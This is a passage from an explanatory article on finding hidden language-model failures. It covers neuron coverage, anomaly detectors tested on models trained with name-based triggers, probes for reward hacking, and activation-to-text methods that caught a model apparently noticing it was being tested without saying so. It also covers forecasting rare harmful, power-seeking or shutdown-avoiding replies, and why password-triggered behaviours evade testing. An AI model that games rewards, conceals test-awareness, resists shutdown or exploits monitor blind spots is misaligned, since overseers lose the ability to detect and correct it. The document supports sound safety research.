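| Neurons above their training maximum | 1,801 |
| Neurons above their training maximum or below their minimum | 1,815 |
| All three measures | 2,045 |

Using all three measures raised the share of error-causing texts by 4.56 percentage points over random changes, or 29% more errors. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the counts support the higher figure. Ordinary neuron coverage found only 15 more errors than random changes did, a difference that could easily be chance.

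### Why full coverage of parts is not coverage of behaviour

A narrow set of tests can cover nearly all of a model's neurons. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 prompts by altering 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers. While Llama-2-7B replied to these prompts, 99.6% of its neurons exceeded the threshold at least once. Coverage was 32% when they counted only neurons that ranked among the most active in their layer. They also report that their measures helped find more failures than several existing methods. Coverage can therefore help guide a search for failures even when a high score is poor evidence that testing is complete.

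Part of the problem is that behaviour depends on combinations of parts. In GPT-OSS-20B, the router picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Eight tokens could be enough to run every expert once, since 8 × 4 = 32. But the number of possible choices is far larger:

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960 per layer

35,960²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ paths through all 24 layers

Those eight tokens would follow at most eight of these paths. Even a test with 10¹⁵ tokens would cover no more than about one path in 10⁹⁴. This overstates the difficulty, because the router would never choose most paths and many others probably do nearly the same thing. But two tokens can also follow the same path with different hidden states and produce different outputs. A tester therefore can't treat the number of paths as the number of behaviours, but there are so many paths that knowing every expert has run tells the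 tester little.

Counting smaller combinations helps only a little. An MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 34 million pairs and 92 billion groups of three. Ren and colleagues left one such measure out of their experiments because the computation it requires grows exponentially with group size.

A part of the network that serves several purposes can also count as covered after a test of only one of them. For example, Lasy and colleagues' expert for both C code and herbs would count as covered after a test on C, even if no test mentioned a herb.

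### Flagging unusual activity

After release, developers can compare a model's internal activity with a record of what was normal in testing. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposed a version of this in 2022 called mechanistic anomaly detection. A detector learns the pattern of internal activity on trusted inputs, for which developers know that the model behaves well. It then flags any input that produces very different activity. Developers don't have to describe the bad behaviour or its trigger in advance.

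Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. One, which closely resembles neuron coverage, represents a model's activations with sparse autoencoder features and counts the features that fire on a new input but never fired on the trusted inputs.

Another detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations is from the trusted average:

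d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the vector of activations and μ is its average on the trusted inputs. The matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both output 1, the distance is about 1. If one outputs 1 and the other −1, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself. A record of which neurons had fired would miss this kind of anomaly because it treats each neuron separately.

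Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based on effects instead of activity. These estimate how much the answer would change if each attention head were ablated, and flag inputs with an unusual pattern of effects. In principle, such a detector could detect that the model reached an answer in a different way even if its activations looked ordinary.

### Perfect on arithmetic, close to chance elsewhere

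To test the detectors, Johnston and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-type prompts from hard questions in which all the names were new.

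The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Bob-type prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice-type prompt. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
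| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on arithmetic, but the average detector did no better than guessing on sentiment with either model. Some failures on other questions occurred because the model had not learned the faulty rule, so there was nothing unusual to detect. However, Llama had learned to answer differently on both population and sentiment questions, and the detectors still did badly.

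The population questions were also flawed. For Alice-type names, the right answer changed from "true" on the easier questions to "false" on all the hard ones, so even ordinary test questions differed sharply from the trusted ones. This could have made the detectors less accurate, although Mistral's worked despite the same imbalance.

Trying a different detector seldom helped. The feature-counting and Mahalanobis detectors succeeded and failed on the same question types and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores. The effect-based detectors differed more from these two. They were worse overall, but sometimes did slightly better than chance where the activity-based ones failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds gave no improvement.

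The detectors did somewhat better when they could also learn from the unlabelled test prompts, which included Bob-type ones. Llama's best average score rose from 0.76 to 0.79, and Mistral's from 0.85 to 0.94. A developer could use this approach to reduce a recurring problem, but it is less suited to catching a dangerous behaviour the first time it occurs.

An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection was usually easier. A detector could succeed just by flagging prompts that contained a new name. In real use, many harmless requests contain something new, so such a detector would raise many false alarms. It would also miss any bad behaviour that had gone unnoticed in the trusted data, because it would classify the activity behind that behaviour as normal.

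Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may work as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and more realistic tests. Their questions and triggers were simple, and detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models.

### Monitors that look for a known problem

Other monitors examine a model's activations for signs of a particular problem, and many use a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The company reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that its probes can detect it in real time.

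Probes can fail when the problem differs from the one in their training data. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also recognise the faulty rules. Its AUROC on Mistral averaged 0.64, and on addition it was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

A more open-ended method translates activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. A close reconstruction means that the description preserved much of the information in the vector. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model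 apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description may be wrong or misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents given these descriptions were better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

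Anthropic has prioritised detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team has moved away from the long-term goal of fully explaining how models work, and towards research that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that developers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

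### Behaviours too rare to appear in tests

A behaviour can escape testing simply because it is rare. Suppose each use of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. The probability of at least one occurrence in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For 10,000 tests, this is about 1%, so the tests will almost certainly miss the behaviour. In ten million uses after release, it will occur about ten times on average. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

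A clean result in 10,000 tests therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only behaviours that occur more often than about once in 3,300 uses. A behaviour just below that limit would occur about 3,000 times in ten million uses.

Testers can learn more by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many replies to the prompt or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular reply. A prompt can have a measurable probability of a harmful reply even if the model refuses every time the testers try it.

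The prompts with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, and larger sets of prompts tend to contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ K × n⁻ᶜ,

where K and c are constants estimated from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Making the set ten times larger has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. The testers could then expect a prompt that works one time in ten, although the worst they had seen worked one time in 10,000.

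Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they forecast the probability of one specific harmful reply to the most effective prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average prompt. They also forecast whether instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose options that increased its own power or avoided a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

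These forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the testers had used, and real use can be far larger. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but attackers adapt their prompts to a model's weaknesses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. A behaviour that depends on a secret password is even harder to forecast, because prompts without the password may show no rising probability to extrapolate from. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient testing method can find certain planted behaviours.

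Monitoring during use avoids having to predict what users will send, but false alarms are a serious problem when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one reply in a million is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. Over ten million uses, it would catch about nine of the ten bad replies and also flag about 100,000 harmless ones.
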